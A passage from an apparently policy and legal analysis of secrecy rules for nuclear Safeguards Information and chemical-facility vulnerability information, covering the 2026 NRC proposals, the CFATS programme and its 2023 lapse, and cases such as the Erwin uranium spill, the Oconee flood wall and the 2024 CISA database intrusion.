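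The NRC (2026) had proposed the changes in March. Under that proposal, opponents would include more of their evidence in their first filings, when they might still be waiting for access to SGI. They would normally get more time only for extraordinary events outside their control. If an extension could delay the whole case past the planned end of the staff's review, they would have to show "unavoidable and extreme circumstances".

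The NRC cited an earlier case, also involving Catawba, in which a delay had met this stricter test. A presiding officer had extended the time to request a hearing because security information was unavailable shortly after the September 2001 attacks. That precedent would help an opponent who lost access during a national emergency more than one whose expert was waiting for a routine background check.

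### The 2026 proposal on handling

The security proposal the NRC published in June would relax the controls on SGI in electronic form. It would not shorten the list of protected information, loosen the tests for access or release anyone from the duty not to disclose SGI.

The first change concerns phone and video calls. Except in emergencies, people can currently discuss SGI remotely only on devices the NRC has approved. The NRC would let them use commercially available digital systems without separate approval if the encryption meets a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Draft guidance would cover risks that encryption can't remove. For example, callers might have to turn off automatic transcription and recording, and make sure that nobody unauthorised is in the room.

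The second change would let people view SGI on networked computers. The files would stay on a computer or server locked inside a security container, and an authorised engineer elsewhere would work with them through a "virtual desktop", which shows them on her screen without storing them on her machine. The company would have to prevent her from saving a copy there, whether by accident or on purpose. It would also have to apply NIST's security controls for sensitive unclassified information and keep a written record of how it did so.

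Companies that design new reactors stand to gain the most. The NRC wants them to build security into a plant from the start, so many engineers need to work with protected details. If those details must stay on stand-alone computers, an engineer who moves a wall in the main design may have to go to another machine to check whether the change exposes a pump to attack.

The NRC's broader reason was that it had historically expected SGI "to be treated more like classified information" and that the current restrictions no longer fit the threat environment. It also cited SGI's unclassified status and the design basis threat's focus on non-state attackers.

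The argument about unclassified status is reasonable, especially since the present rules let a company mail a security plan but not store it on a well-protected internal network. The argument about attackers is weaker. Although a plant's guards do not have to defeat a foreign army, a foreign intelligence service could steal the plan from a network and give it to a smaller group that the guards do have to defeat. A thief could also copy thousands of pages from a badly configured server without anyone noticing, whereas a missing envelope usually contains one document and someone may report it.

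The locked server and the virtual desktop would reduce that risk if companies set them up properly. For information sent electronically, though, the proposal would replace "high assurance" of protection before and after transmission with "reasonable assurance", the same change it would make for physical security. Companies could also keep their present stand-alone computers.

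## Chemical facility plans and vulnerability information

Chemical plants came under federal security rules long after nuclear plants did, and Congress never made the chemical rules permanent. Section 550 of the Homeland Security appropriations act for 2007 required DHS to write security standards for high-risk chemical facilities. DHS published them in April 2007 as the *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007), part 27 of Title 6 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Congress gave the programme a fuller legal basis in the *Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act of 2014*, which became sections 621 to 629 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code. That authority was also temporary and expired in July 2023.

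The programme covered a small share of the industry. About 45,000 US facilities produced, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023, and CISA ranked about 3,200 of them, or 7 per cent, as high-risk. These figures come from *Chemical Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

### From the first report to an approved plan

Suppose a distributor keeps a toxic gas in portable cylinders at a warehouse on the edge of a town. The quantities in this example are invented, but the steps follow the rules as they stood before the lapse.

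DHS had a list of more than 300 "chemicals of interest", with a threshold quantity for each kind of danger. Attackers might release a chemical into the air, steal it to make a weapon, or tamper with a shipment of it. The rules for counting a chemical toward its threshold also depended on the danger. For theft, a site counted only chemicals in packaging made for transport, presumably because thieves can take a cylinder but not the gas in a fixed pipe.

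If a warehouse holds 450 pounds of a gas whose reporting threshold for theft risk is 500 pounds, and a delivery brings the total to 550, the owner has 60 days to file a Top-Screen, an online questionnaire about the site and its chemicals. A company officer, or someone the officer names, must vouch for the answers. Congress exempted public water systems, so a city waterworks could hold ten times as much of the gas without filing. Congress also exempted some sites that already had other security regulators, including nuclear plants.

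If an owner filed nothing, DHS could presume the site was high-risk and order a report. If the owner still refused, DHS could impose a fine or close the site.

DHS used the Top-Screen to decide whether a site was high-risk and to place it provisionally in one of four tiers, with the most dangerous sites in Tier 1. Suppose DHS puts the warehouse in Tier 3. The owner has 90 days from DHS's notice to submit a security vulnerability assessment, which identifies what attackers might want, who they might be, where the site is weak, how likely an attack is to succeed and what would reduce the risk. The owner finds that the back fence has no alarm and that thieves could open the cylinder cage with bolt cutters. DHS reviews the assessment and confirms the tier.

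The site security plan is due within 120 days of a further notice. It must address every weakness identified in the assessment and explain how the warehouse will meet whichever of the programme's 18 performance standards apply to it.

Several standards covered the site itself. Owners had to secure the perimeter, protect likely targets, control who came in, and deter, detect and delay an attack. Other standards dealt with shipping and storage, theft, sabotage by insiders, and cyberattacks. Owners also needed an emergency response plan, reliable alarms and communications, security training, and background checks on staff. They had to increase protection when the general threat rose and respond to any particular threat that DHS identified. The remaining standards were administrative and required owners to report serious incidents, investigate suspicious activity, put named people in charge of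 security, and keep records.

These standards demanded less than the nuclear rules do. A nuclear plant must be able to defeat the attackers described in its design basis threat, whereas a chemical site had to delay attackers long enough for an appropriate response, which could include local police.

An owner could submit an alternative security programme, such as one designed by an industry association, in place of the standard plan if DHS found that it gave equivalent protection. Tier 4 sites could also use one in place of the vulnerability assessment.

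DHS reviewed each plan in two steps. If the plan looked adequate on paper, DHS sent the owner a Letter of Authorization and then inspected the site, normally with 24 hours' notice. If the inspection showed that the site met the requirements, DHS sent a Letter of Approval, and the owner had to carry out the plan. The owner then audited its own compliance every year, and CISA was supposed to inspect every two years. A Tier 3 site also had to file a new Top-Screen about three years after approval, or within 60 days of a major change to the site.

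An owner that reduced its risk could leave the programme. If the warehouse switched to small deliveries and never held more than 200 pounds of gas, it could ask DHS to reconsider its status and expect an answer within 45 days. In the House debate recorded in *Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act of 2023* (Congressional Record, 2023), Representative Payne of New Jersey said the number of high-risk sites had fallen from more than 7,000 to fewer than 3,500. He credited the programme, though the totals don't show how many sites left the list because their owners had cut their stocks rather than for other reasons.

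### Why DHS could not insist on a guard

Under section 622 of the U.S. Code, DHS could not reject a plan "based on the presence or absence of a particular security measure", but it had to reject a plan that did not meet the performance standards.

Suppose the warehouse's plan adds an alarm to the back fence but no night guard. Thieves would need four minutes to reach and open the cage and three more to load a van, while the police would take ten minutes to arrive. DHS could reject the plan for failing the standard on delay, because the thieves would leave three minutes before the police came, but it could not reject the plan for lacking a guard. The owner might then hire a guard or buy a cage that takes five minutes longer to open.

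Payne said that regulated companies were among the programme's strongest supporters because it focused on outcomes and left security decisions to them. This flexibility left DHS reviewers with no simple minimum to enforce. They had to show that a site's measures would fail as a whole, which is harder than showing that a guard post is empty. The rule would presumably also have stopped DHS from rejecting a plan because the owner had not switched to a safer chemical, even where a switch would have removed the danger.

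The published standards let the owner choose the security measures, so only the plan showed whether a particular warehouse relied on a guard, a cage or a camera.

### Orders, fines and appeals

If an inspector found a broken camera at the warehouse, section 624 of the U.S. Code required DHS to explain the problem in writing, offer to discuss it and order the owner to fix it by a date no more than 180 days away. DHS could fine the owner, close the site or do both only if the owner did not comply. By 2023 the maximum fine was $41,093 a day, so an owner who ignored an order for 30 days could owe about $1.2 million.

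There were exceptions. An owner that failed to report to DHS at all, or knowingly gave it false information, could face a penalty directly. If someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the head of CISA could order emergency measures or a shutdown without a hearing.

An owner that disputed an order had seven days to ask for a review. A DHS lawyer who had not worked on the investigation heard the case, and DHS had to prove the facts behind its decision. The losing side could appeal to the head of CISA. Any lawyer the owner brought had to be qualified to see Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI), because the evidence would probably include the plan.

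### What the secrecy rule covered

The duty to protect CVI came from section 27.400 of the regulations, *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations. The section protected documents by type, including vulnerability assessments, site security plans, letters approving them and inspection papers. It also protected information that DHS gathered to decide whether a site was high-risk.

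The list included every record that the programme required a site to keep, so the warehouse had to protect even the sign-in sheet from its security training. DHS could also add other security information that it judged to be similar.

Section 623 of the U.S. Code, the statute behind the regulation, required DHS to protect chemical security information in a way consistent with the protection of similar information under the maritime security law. Neither the statute nor the regulation required DHS to find that releasing a document would cause harm. The law on Safeguards Information does require such a finding, and it limits the NRC to the minimum restrictions needed.

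Coyle noted in *ChemLock and Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information* that companies had to protect the reports they sent to DHS as CVI, but not the information they had used to write them. The 550-pound figure in the warehouse's Top-Screen was therefore CVI, but the owner could still show its accountant or insurer the delivery receipts that added up to that figure.

### Who had to protect it

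Section 27.400 bound everyone with a need to know CVI, and anyone else who obtained information that they knew, or "should reasonably know", was CVI. A passenger who found the warehouse's plan on a train would almost certainly have been covered, because every page had to carry the full name of the category and a warning not to disclose it. If he had found only an unmarked page with a sketch of a cage, he could have argued more convincingly that he could not have known it was CVI. The NRC's rule applies to anyone who acquires Safeguards Information, with no test of what they knew.

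Anyone who had CVI and should have recognised it had the same duties as the warehouse's security manager. Both had to keep it in a safe or another secure container when it was not with them, show it only to people with a need to know, refer other requests to DHS, and destroy it when they no longer needed it for security work. If they heard CVI in conversation, they were supposed to make a reasonable effort to write it down and mark it, which created another document that could be lost.

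The rule also required anyone it covered to tell DHS promptly if they learned that CVI had reached a person without a need to know. It made no exception for journalists. Read literally, it required a reporter who received the warehouse's plan from an employee to report the leak, although doing so might expose her source.

DHS could respond to a leak with a civil penalty, or order someone to return the information or stop disclosing it. The statute set penalties for violating an order, so DHS would probably have had to order the reporter to stop before it could fine her, and that order would be a prior restraint. Section 27.400 set no criminal penalty for a leak, though federal employees could face discipline at work.

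### Access and local officials

Access normally required a need to know and an Authorized User number, as CISA's *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* explains. To get a number, a person completed training and applied. DHS could also demand a background check or a signed nondisclosure agreement, but the regulation did not require either for everyone.

The process was quick compared with the fingerprinting and trustworthiness review for Safeguards Information. CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2024) estimated that an application took 30 minutes and recorded 14,252 applicants in 2022, more than four for each high-risk site.

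The need-to-know test was harder for outsiders to meet. A person usually qualified by doing, supervising or training for security work that DHS had approved or directed, or by advising someone who did. A technician who installed the fence alarm could see the part of the plan about alarms, but a neighbour who wanted to know whether the warehouse was safe could not unless DHS chose to make an exception. CFATS also had no equivalent of the nuclear licensing hearing, in which a member of the public can try to show that a protected document is necessary for a dispute.

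Congress wanted emergency services to know more about a chemical site than its neighbours did. Section 623 required DHS to give state and local officials the information needed to prepare first responders for an incident there. A fire chief might learn, for example, which building held gas cylinders and what the gas did to people who breathed it. But officials still needed a reason to see the material, and DHS decided what to share. The section also prevented state and local disclosure laws from making the shared material public. In the 2023 debate, Payne said that Democrats had proposed ten amendments, partly to improve information sharing with first responders, and that Republicans had not adopted them for fear of complicating the renewal in the Senate.

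### Treatment as classified information

Congress directed that CVI be "treated as if the information were classified" in proceedings to enforce section 623. This affected how CVI was handled as evidence. It did not make the plan a classified document, and warehouse staff did not need security clearances to read it.

In an enforcement case within DHS, the department alone decided whether the accused company and its lawyer needed particular CVI to answer the charges. It could check their backgrounds first.

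If an enforcement case went to court, the government could ask the judge in private to let it black out parts of a document, provide a summary, or admit the facts that the CVI would tend to prove. The judge had to agree if the substitute was enough to prepare a defence. Suppose DHS accused the owner of ignoring an order to repair the fence alarm. A summary confirming that the alarm had been broken for six weeks might be enough for the defence, without the diagram of its sensor locations. If the judge refused the request, the government could appeal before the trial went any further.

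In other lawsuits, the parties had no access to CVI unless the Secretary of Homeland Security chose to allow it. Suppose thieves broke open a cylinder and the gas injured a neighbour, who then sued the owner for negligence. The best evidence of what the owner knew about the cage would be the facility's vulnerability assessment, which the neighbour could not get without the Secretary's permission. She could still ask for the delivery receipts and question employees about facts they knew from their ordinary work, though the line between those facts and CVI might be unclear.

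The Freedom of Information Act did not apply to CVI. If a government record mixed CVI with other information, DHS could remove the CVI and release the rest.

| | CVI, before the lapse | Safeguards Information |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | 6 U.S.C. 623, a temporary law that required no finding of harm | Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, a permanent law that requires a finding of harm and minimum restrictions |
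| People bound | People with a need to know, and anyone who knew or should have known what they had | Anyone who produces, receives or acquires it |
| Access test | Need to know, training and an Authorized User number, with a background check if DHS wanted one | Need to know, an FBI criminal history check and a finding of trustworthiness |
| Penalty | Orders to return information or stop disclosing it, and civil penalties of up to $41,093 a day for a facility that violated an order | Civil penalties, originally up to $100,000 per violation per day, and prison for wilful violations |
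| Review | A DHS lawyer, then the head of CISA, and presumably a court after that | A court can decide afresh whether section 147 applies, and a presiding officer settles access disputes in licensing hearings |

### How the programme lapsed

The House bill, which passed by 409 votes to 1, only moved the expiry of the programme's authority from 2023 to 2025. On 26 July, the day before the deadline, Senator Gary Peters of Michigan asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, as the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) shows. This procedure avoids a long debate but fails if a single senator objects.

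Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the bill to continue the chemical security programme. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, Paul said "nobody will notice" the programme's end because companies had already strengthened their sites and would not tear down their fences. He also argued that national regulations favour big companies and keep small ones out of the market. Several industry groups, including some representing small companies, wanted the programme to continue. In a later interview with 3E, a representative of a chemical distributors' association said one senator had held up the bill for unrelated policy reasons.

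The Senate left for its August recess without a deal. CISA announced on its web page *Reporting Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) Incidents* that it could no longer require facilities to report their chemicals or carry out their security plans, and that it would not inspect them. The warehouse owner could switch off the fence alarm, and could store ten times as much gas without telling CISA, though other safety and environmental laws might still apply.

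Representative Laurel Lee of Florida later proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill to restore the programme. It evidently failed, since GAO still described the programme as discontinued in September 2026. Paul now chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, which would probably handle any renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October that he would not accept a long-term renewal of a different security law unless it included a provision on speech.

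### What the lapse did to security

CISA told GAO that it had not assessed how the end of CFATS affected security. Its officials could describe problems that inspectors used to find, such as unmonitored intrusion alarms and missing background checks, but they no longer had a way to find them across the industry. GAO also wanted to examine the programme's old data on inspections and violations, but CISA no longer kept the data in a form that GAO could readily review, and GAO concluded that the data were not reliable enough to use.

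The clearest loss was terrorist vetting. Companies can check a job applicant's criminal record but cannot search the government's terrorist watchlist. Under CFATS they could send names to CISA, or rely on other federal programmes that made the same check, such as the one that issues identity cards to port workers. CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people when its authority lapsed. CISA officials and all the companies and associations GAO interviewed called the loss of this service the most significant challenge since CFATS ended.

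DHS said the vetting identified 13 people on the watchlist. If the total of 500,000 covers everyone the programme checked, that is about one match for every 38,000 people. A match does not prove that someone planned an attack, and the programme may have deterred others from applying for jobs. CISA's direct costs were small, about $500,000 a year for roughly eight years, or about $300,000 per match.

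Paul may have been right that most companies would keep security measures such as fences, and GAO found no measurements that contradicted him. The six companies in its sample had all been part of CFATS, and GAO warned that their views might not represent the industry. But the vetting did stop, and companies could not replace it on their own.

GAO recommended that CISA find and offer voluntary ways to vet workers, and ask Congress for new powers if it needed them. DHS refused, saying that collecting personal information for a voluntary programme would raise legal, privacy and resource problems, and that people would need a way to challenge mistakes. DHS asked GAO to close the recommendation because CISA already offered companies other help, but GAO left it open.

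The concern about mistakes has some merit. Under CFATS, a worker whom DHS identified as a potential security threat could challenge the finding before a neutral officer. That procedure is no longer in effect, like the rest of the regulations. But Congress could create a new one, and GAO's recommendation included asking Congress for legislation.

CISA has also lost many of the people who might run a voluntary programme. Its active chemical security staff fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 a year later. Companies told GAO that they had been able to discuss weaknesses frankly with their old contacts at the agency, and that many owners no longer knew whom to call.

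### What remains of the CVI duties

The CVI rule is still printed in the Code of Federal Regulations, but CISA's November 2024 notice described the text, expressly including the requirements to protect information, as "inactive due to the lapse in authority". This is the agency's reading of the law rather than a court's, but CISA would find it awkward to argue the opposite in a case against someone who disclosed an old plan.

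CISA relies on a different statute to protect the records it already holds. Section 652(e)(1)(J) of Title 6 makes the agency responsible for protecting the material it receives against unauthorised disclosure and for using it only for official duties. CISA therefore still treats old plans as CVI and requires anyone who wants to see them to become an Authorized User. The White House budget office approved the continued use of the application form in May 2025, as Chemical Facility Security News reported. In a September 2024 Federal Register notice, CISA estimated that only about 150 people a year would apply if Congress did not revive CFATS.

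Section 652 imposes duties on CISA but appears to impose none on anyone outside the government. If the warehouse's former security manager handed the 2022 plan to a reporter today, CISA, by its own account, could not enforce section 27.400 against either of them. The owner could still sue the manager if the manager had signed a confidentiality agreement, and any agreement the manager had signed with DHS might still bind him. A CISA employee who leaked the agency's copy could face discipline.

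Leaks from before the lapse could still carry penalties, because a general federal statute preserves penalties that people incurred under a temporary law before it expired. But someone who leaked CVI in 2022 probably incurred no penalty unless they had disobeyed a DHS order to stop, so few old cases are likely to survive.

It is less clear whether copies in government files are still protected. Section 623 exempted CVI from the Freedom of Information Act and state disclosure laws, but that authority ended with the programme. CISA did not say in its 2024 notices whether old records remain exempt. If someone requested the warehouse's plan, CISA might have to rely on an ordinary exemption, such as the one for confidential business information. A county with a copy would have to look for a similar exemption in state law.

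The CVI system does not cover new information. CISA still offers chemical companies free advice through ChemLock, a voluntary programme, and some of that advice depends on knowing where a site is weak. Coyle wrote that CISA never applied CVI protection to ChemLock because it had no statutory authority to do so. Some of the information companies volunteer might qualify for protection under a separate scheme, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information. Coyle proposed that any law authorising ChemLock should extend the CVI standards to the information companies give it and presume that local police and first responders have a need to know.

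## What secrecy protected and what it hid

Nobody can say how many attacks secrecy prevented, because nobody has run the same plants with and without secret security plans. RAND found public data too limited to compare regimes. The handful of known cases is a skewed sample, because there is usually no record of attackers whom secrecy discouraged and no public record of failures that stayed secret.

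Most of the known cases also involved weaker labels than SGI or CVI. Agencies use markings such as "Official Use Only" to keep unclassified papers from the public, and officials can apply them without the finding of harm that section 147 requires for SGI.

### The case for secrecy

Many of the weaknesses described in a security plan take a long time to fix. A company can change a stolen password in a minute, but strengthening a wall or moving a guard post might take a year. An attacker who read the plan for the invented plant with two cooling pumps would learn that disabling the fence alarm cuts the guards' margin from 115 seconds to 45, and would still know this after the plant got its copy back.

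Attackers without the security plan have to watch the site, recruit an insider or guess. Watching and recruiting give someone a chance to notice them, and guessing may lead them to overestimate the defences. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) gave an example from the 9/11 Commission's report. Al-Qaeda operatives considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it, partly because they wrongly thought the airspace around it was protected. Their mistake shows that a false belief about a plant's defences can help protect it, though Lyman did not claim that secrecy caused the mistake.

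The lack of documented cases where secrecy prevented an attack is weak evidence against secrecy. If an attacker gives up because he can't learn how fast the guards respond, the NRC usually has no way of knowing.

People outside the company can also check a plan that the public never sees. NRC inspectors carried out 162 security inspections in 2025 and recorded 64 findings. Congress receives details that the public does not, and an opponent in a licensing case can sometimes get access, as Lyman did in the Catawba dispute. If these people check thoroughly and get honest answers, the public loses much less by not seeing the plan.

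### Results of mock attacks

The NRC publishes national totals from its force-on-force exercises. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 33 exercises in 2025, from inspections of 17 power plants and one nuclear fuel facility. The NRC rated 30 of them effective. It rated one "marginal", meaning the attackers destroyed part but not all of a target set, as if they had reached only one of the invented plant's pumps. In the other two, rated "ineffective", the site failed to show that it could carry out its approved defence. The NRC counted eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, never more than two in a year.

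The public report does not name the sites that did badly or explain what went wrong. Further details are in an enclosure marked "Official Use Only—Security-Related Information", a weaker label than SGI. The NRC says it withholds details of its more serious inspection findings so that possible adversaries don't learn where plants are vulnerable. The same reasoning applies to a failed exercise, at least until the plant has fixed the problem.

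The public summary can make security look better than it is. Each of the eight ineffective exercises led to a "Green" finding, the lowest grade, meaning very low security significance. Someone who looked only at the colours for 2025 would learn that no power plant had a finding above Green, but not that two defences had failed in exercises.

Lyman's history of an earlier testing programme shows what the totals can reveal. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. Of those tested, 27 had failed to stop mock attackers from causing a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened their defences beforehand. The NRC ended the programme that summer after the industry pressed it to. David Orrik, who led the tests, objected internally with the support of other staff, but senior managers refused to change the decision. The dissenters then went to the press, and the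 NRC restored the programme.

Lyman has long criticised the NRC, and he overstated one point. He wrote that 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year, but the NRC recorded no ineffective exercises in 2020 or 2024. He acknowledged that plants now perform much better than in the 1990s. If his account of 1998 is right, internal checks had revealed the problem, but it took publicity to keep the tests going.

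The public may soon lose the totals as well. In a February staff paper, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026) proposed to stop calling exercises "effective" or "ineffective". He argued that simulations and pauses can distort the results, and that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over how to plan the scenarios. He also noted that the NRC would no longer make formal decisions about outcomes, so it would have to change its annual report to Congress. In April, the Commission approved a new way of describing outcomes (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

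Plants may well learn more from an exercise when they are not arguing about the score. But the NRC could leave scores out of its dealings with each plant and still publish a national count. An attacker would learn almost nothing from that count about where to strike.

The Commission also decided that after the 2026–2028 round of exercises, the NRC should observe an exercise conducted by the company instead of running its own. Orrik had dismissed an earlier industry proposal of this kind as "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, the wider changes will keep the basic goals of security inspection while using about half the resources. The Commission told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines significantly. Even so, the case for keeping plans secret depends on inspectors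 checking what the public can't, so it weakens if they check less.

### The uranium spill at Erwin

Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, makes fuel for the US Navy's reactors and has also converted weapons-grade uranium into fuel for commercial ones. On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked from a pipe at its plant. A supervisor noticed yellow liquid running under a door into a hallway, according to CBS News' *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*.

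The solution could have collected in either of two places, one of them an old lift shaft, and started an uncontrolled nuclear reaction. The NRC thought such a reaction would probably have exposed at least one worker to enough radiation to cause serious illness or death. Nobody was hurt, but the public did not learn of the spill for more than a year.

In 2004 the office that runs the Navy's reactor programme found that the website of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) contained what the office considered protected information about Nuclear Fuel Services' naval work. The NRC responded by sealing every document about Nuclear Fuel Services and the other company that held highly enriched uranium under an NRC licence, labelling them "Official Use Only". It removed more than 1,740 documents from its public archive and put the same label on papers about the policy itself.

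The secrecy also kept people from using a legal right. After investigating the spill, the NRC changed the terms of the company's licence and gave anyone adversely affected 20 days to ask for a hearing. But, as Physics Today's *Secrecy shrouds accident at nuclear plant* reported, it stamped the document announcing this "Official Use Only" too, so nobody outside knew there was anything to contest.

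The spill became public through the NRC's annual report to Congress on serious events, which could name the company only after a special vote by the commissioners. In July 2007, the NRC released the licence order, said the order did not identify current security issues, and offered a new 20-day period for hearing requests (NRC, 2007). If that was true of the order in July, it was probably also true when the NRC first withheld it.

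Commissioner Edward McGaffigan told a closed meeting that the NRC did not want to release security information that would help a terrorist, but that this was "entirely separate" from dealing with an accident that could have killed a worker. The policy did not make that distinction. An NRC spokesman said it could be hard to separate the company's secret naval work from its commercial work. That explains some caution, but the leak happened on the commercial side.

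The reporting duty to Congress worked in this case, though slowly. The case is poor evidence against the SGI rules, because they cover security measures, which an account of a leaking pipe would not ordinarily reveal. It was easy to hide a safety failure along with the Navy's secrets because the label used lacked the limits in section 147.

### Flood risk at Oconee

The Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina has three reactors and stands about 11 miles downstream of the Jocassee Dam. A five-foot wall protects equipment that would cool the reactors if normal power failed. Duke Energy, the plant's owner, had known since at least 1992 that the wall was too low to keep out the flood if the dam broke, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Is NRC Hiding an American Fukushima?*.

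On 18 September 2012 Criscione, an NRC engineer, sent the agency's chairman a letter about the flood danger at Oconee, with copies to congressional staff. Whistleblower law may protect such disclosures to Congress. In the covering email, *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station*, he wrote that a dam failure would cause all three reactors to melt down (Criscione, 2012). He compared this to the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where flooding led to three meltdowns. He put Oconee's risk of severe core damage at about one in 10,000 a year, ten times that of similar US plants.

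The NRC had withheld most of the relevant documents as "Security-Related Information". Criscione objected that none of them mentioned terrorism or sabotage. They were about natural events and flaws in the dam's design or construction, and the remedy was a higher wall. If officials thought someone might attack the dam, they should have protected it within months of recognising the danger in 2006. Six years later they were still withholding the information, and the deadline for flood protection had slipped from November 2011 to 2016.

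Criscione is persuasive about the delay, but a flood study can help an attacker even if it never mentions terrorism. The water would do the same damage whether an earthquake or a bomb broke the dam, so a document showing that the wall was too low would also show why the dam was worth attacking. That risk was also a reason to raise the wall quickly. Secrecy that lasts longer than the repair should have taken reduces the pressure to fix a danger that is still there.

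The letter does not prove that secrecy caused the delay. Criscione had not worked on the issue and had pieced together the history from agency files. He warned the chairman that he might have missed documents and called some of his points conjecture. His colleague Richard Perkins had more direct experience because he had led a review of dam risks at US nuclear plants. Perkins told HuffPost that the NRC had always meant to publish the review, but that managers began trying to exclude information almost as soon as he started.

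The NRC released some of its correspondence with Duke in January 2013, including an August 2008 request for information about flooding. It also gave Criscione's letter to PEER, a group that supports government whistleblowers. In November 2024 NRC staff decided that the email might contain Critical Electric Infrastructure Information, a category used by the federal energy regulator. The public version now omits how soon after a dam failure Criscione said the reactors would melt down and the containment buildings might break. An attacker might use those times to plan, but people living nearby might want to know them so they can judge whether they could get away.

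### The leaked memo on chemical plans

In November 2011 the new director of the DHS division that ran the chemical security programme, CFATS, wrote a memo to her superior acknowledging that, five years after Congress ordered the programme, the division had not approved any site security plans or carried out any compliance inspections. Fox News published the memo on 22 December, according to Security Magazine's *Measuring Industry Progress After CFATS*.

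The memo was an internal management document that DHS had never intended to release. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Caldwell, 2012), GAO's testimony to Congress, described the memo but left out further details that DHS considered "for official use only", again a weaker label than the one on the plans themselves. The problems it did describe included unskilled staff, poor planning and an overcomplicated review process. Publishing these did not show anyone how to enter a particular warehouse, but it did reveal that the government had not yet approved any warehouse's defences.

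Congress could have asked how many plans DHS had approved, but it depended on DHS for an honest account of the programme. Senator Susan Collins, the senior Republican on the Senate's homeland security committee, said DHS had misled Congress about the programme's effectiveness (Hess, 2011, *DHS Misled Congress About Chem Facility Program, Top Republican Says*). At a 2012 House hearing, the chairman said he was upset that his committee was only then learning of the failures.

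DHS said the memo lacked context and was not a formal audit. The complaint about context was fair, because the memo did not mention that more than 1,600 facilities had removed dangerous chemicals from their sites after assessing their weaknesses. But DHS had spent about $442 million on the programme by the end of fiscal year 2012 and still could not confirm that sites were following adequate plans.

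Approvals were delayed partly because reviewers had treated the 18 performance standards as detailed requirements, which Congress had tried to prevent. DHS then had specialists read each plan in turn and pass it to a single quality reviewer, who became a bottleneck for thousands of plans. In July 2012 it switched to teams that reviewed each plan together, and it approved 18 plans by December.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) estimated that DHS would need roughly seven to nine years to approve the remaining plans. About 3,120 were waiting, and DHS expected to approve 30 to 40 a month. The estimate left out some 900 facilities that DHS had not yet given a final ranking, as well as the compliance inspections that could begin only after approval.

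DHS then worked faster than it had predicted, approving 1,192 plans by October 2014 (Congressional Research Service, 2014). That averages about 53 a month from the start of 2013, a rate that would clear the backlog GAO reported in about five years.

The director had attached a list of proposed fixes to the memo before anyone leaked it, and managers told GAO that they had already begun work on more than a third of the items, so the leak did not start the fixes. It did bring outside scrutiny, but DHS responded internally with more secrecy. Of the 12 managers responsible for the fixes, 11 told GAO they had never been allowed to see the final memo, though the director gave them their parts of the action plan.

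### The 2024 database intrusion

The chemical plans were CVI, and companies submitted them through an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder broke into a device that controlled remote access to the system. The intruder installed a web shell, a hidden program for running commands on the device, and used it several times over two days. CISA discovered the activity on 26 January and took the system offline.

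In a letter to companies that June, CISA (2024) said the intruder might have had access to site security plans, vulnerability assessments, reports of chemical holdings and personal details that companies had submitted to have people checked for terrorist ties. The records dated from June 2007 to July 2023. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied any data or moved beyond the device. CISA had encrypted the files, and the intruder's access did not extend to the keys.

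The encryption may well have protected the plans, although a lack of evidence of theft does not prove that nothing was stolen. The CVI rule could not have done much against this intruder, since someone willing to hack a federal agency was unlikely to obey it.

Collecting the plans at CISA also created a new target. A burglar at the invented warehouse could steal one plan, but an intruder at CISA might have been able to compare the weaknesses of thousands of sites and pick the easiest. The regulator needed copies to review the plans, so some of this risk was unavoidable. CISA could reduce it by storing the plans separately or deleting old ones, but rules about who may discuss the plans would not remove it.

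Companies learned the details slowly. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* noted that the outlet first reported the intrusion in March, when CISA confirmed only that it had taken two systems offline. CISA's letter to companies was dated 20 June, almost five months after the agency found the intruder. The intrusion counted as a "major incident" under federal law because of the number of people and organisations potentially at risk. CISA had never collected contact details for the workers it vetted, so it had to ask their employers to pass on the warning.

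CFATS had lapsed six months before the intrusion, but CISA still held the documents describing where the sites were weak. It had some reason to keep them, because Congress might have revived the programme, and without them companies would have had to file everything again. The law set no deadline for CISA to decide whether that convenience was worth the risk of another break-in.

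## Compelling a company to write a security plan

Most of the plans these secrecy rules protect would not exist, at least in the same form, if the law did not require them. The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, so a company could argue that having to write a security plan and give it to a regulator is compelled speech, and that the government needs a special justification for it.

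The rulings most relevant to this argument concern documents such as investment reports and accounts of how websites treat their users, not plans filed with the NRC or under CFATS. Any answer for security plans therefore depends on analogy, and the analogies mostly favour the government if the plan covers only security.

### Writing as part of regulated conduct

The government's simplest defence is that it is regulating what the company does, and that the required writing is incidental to that. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The Court held that the government may regulate expressive conduct if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and limits speech no more than that interest requires.

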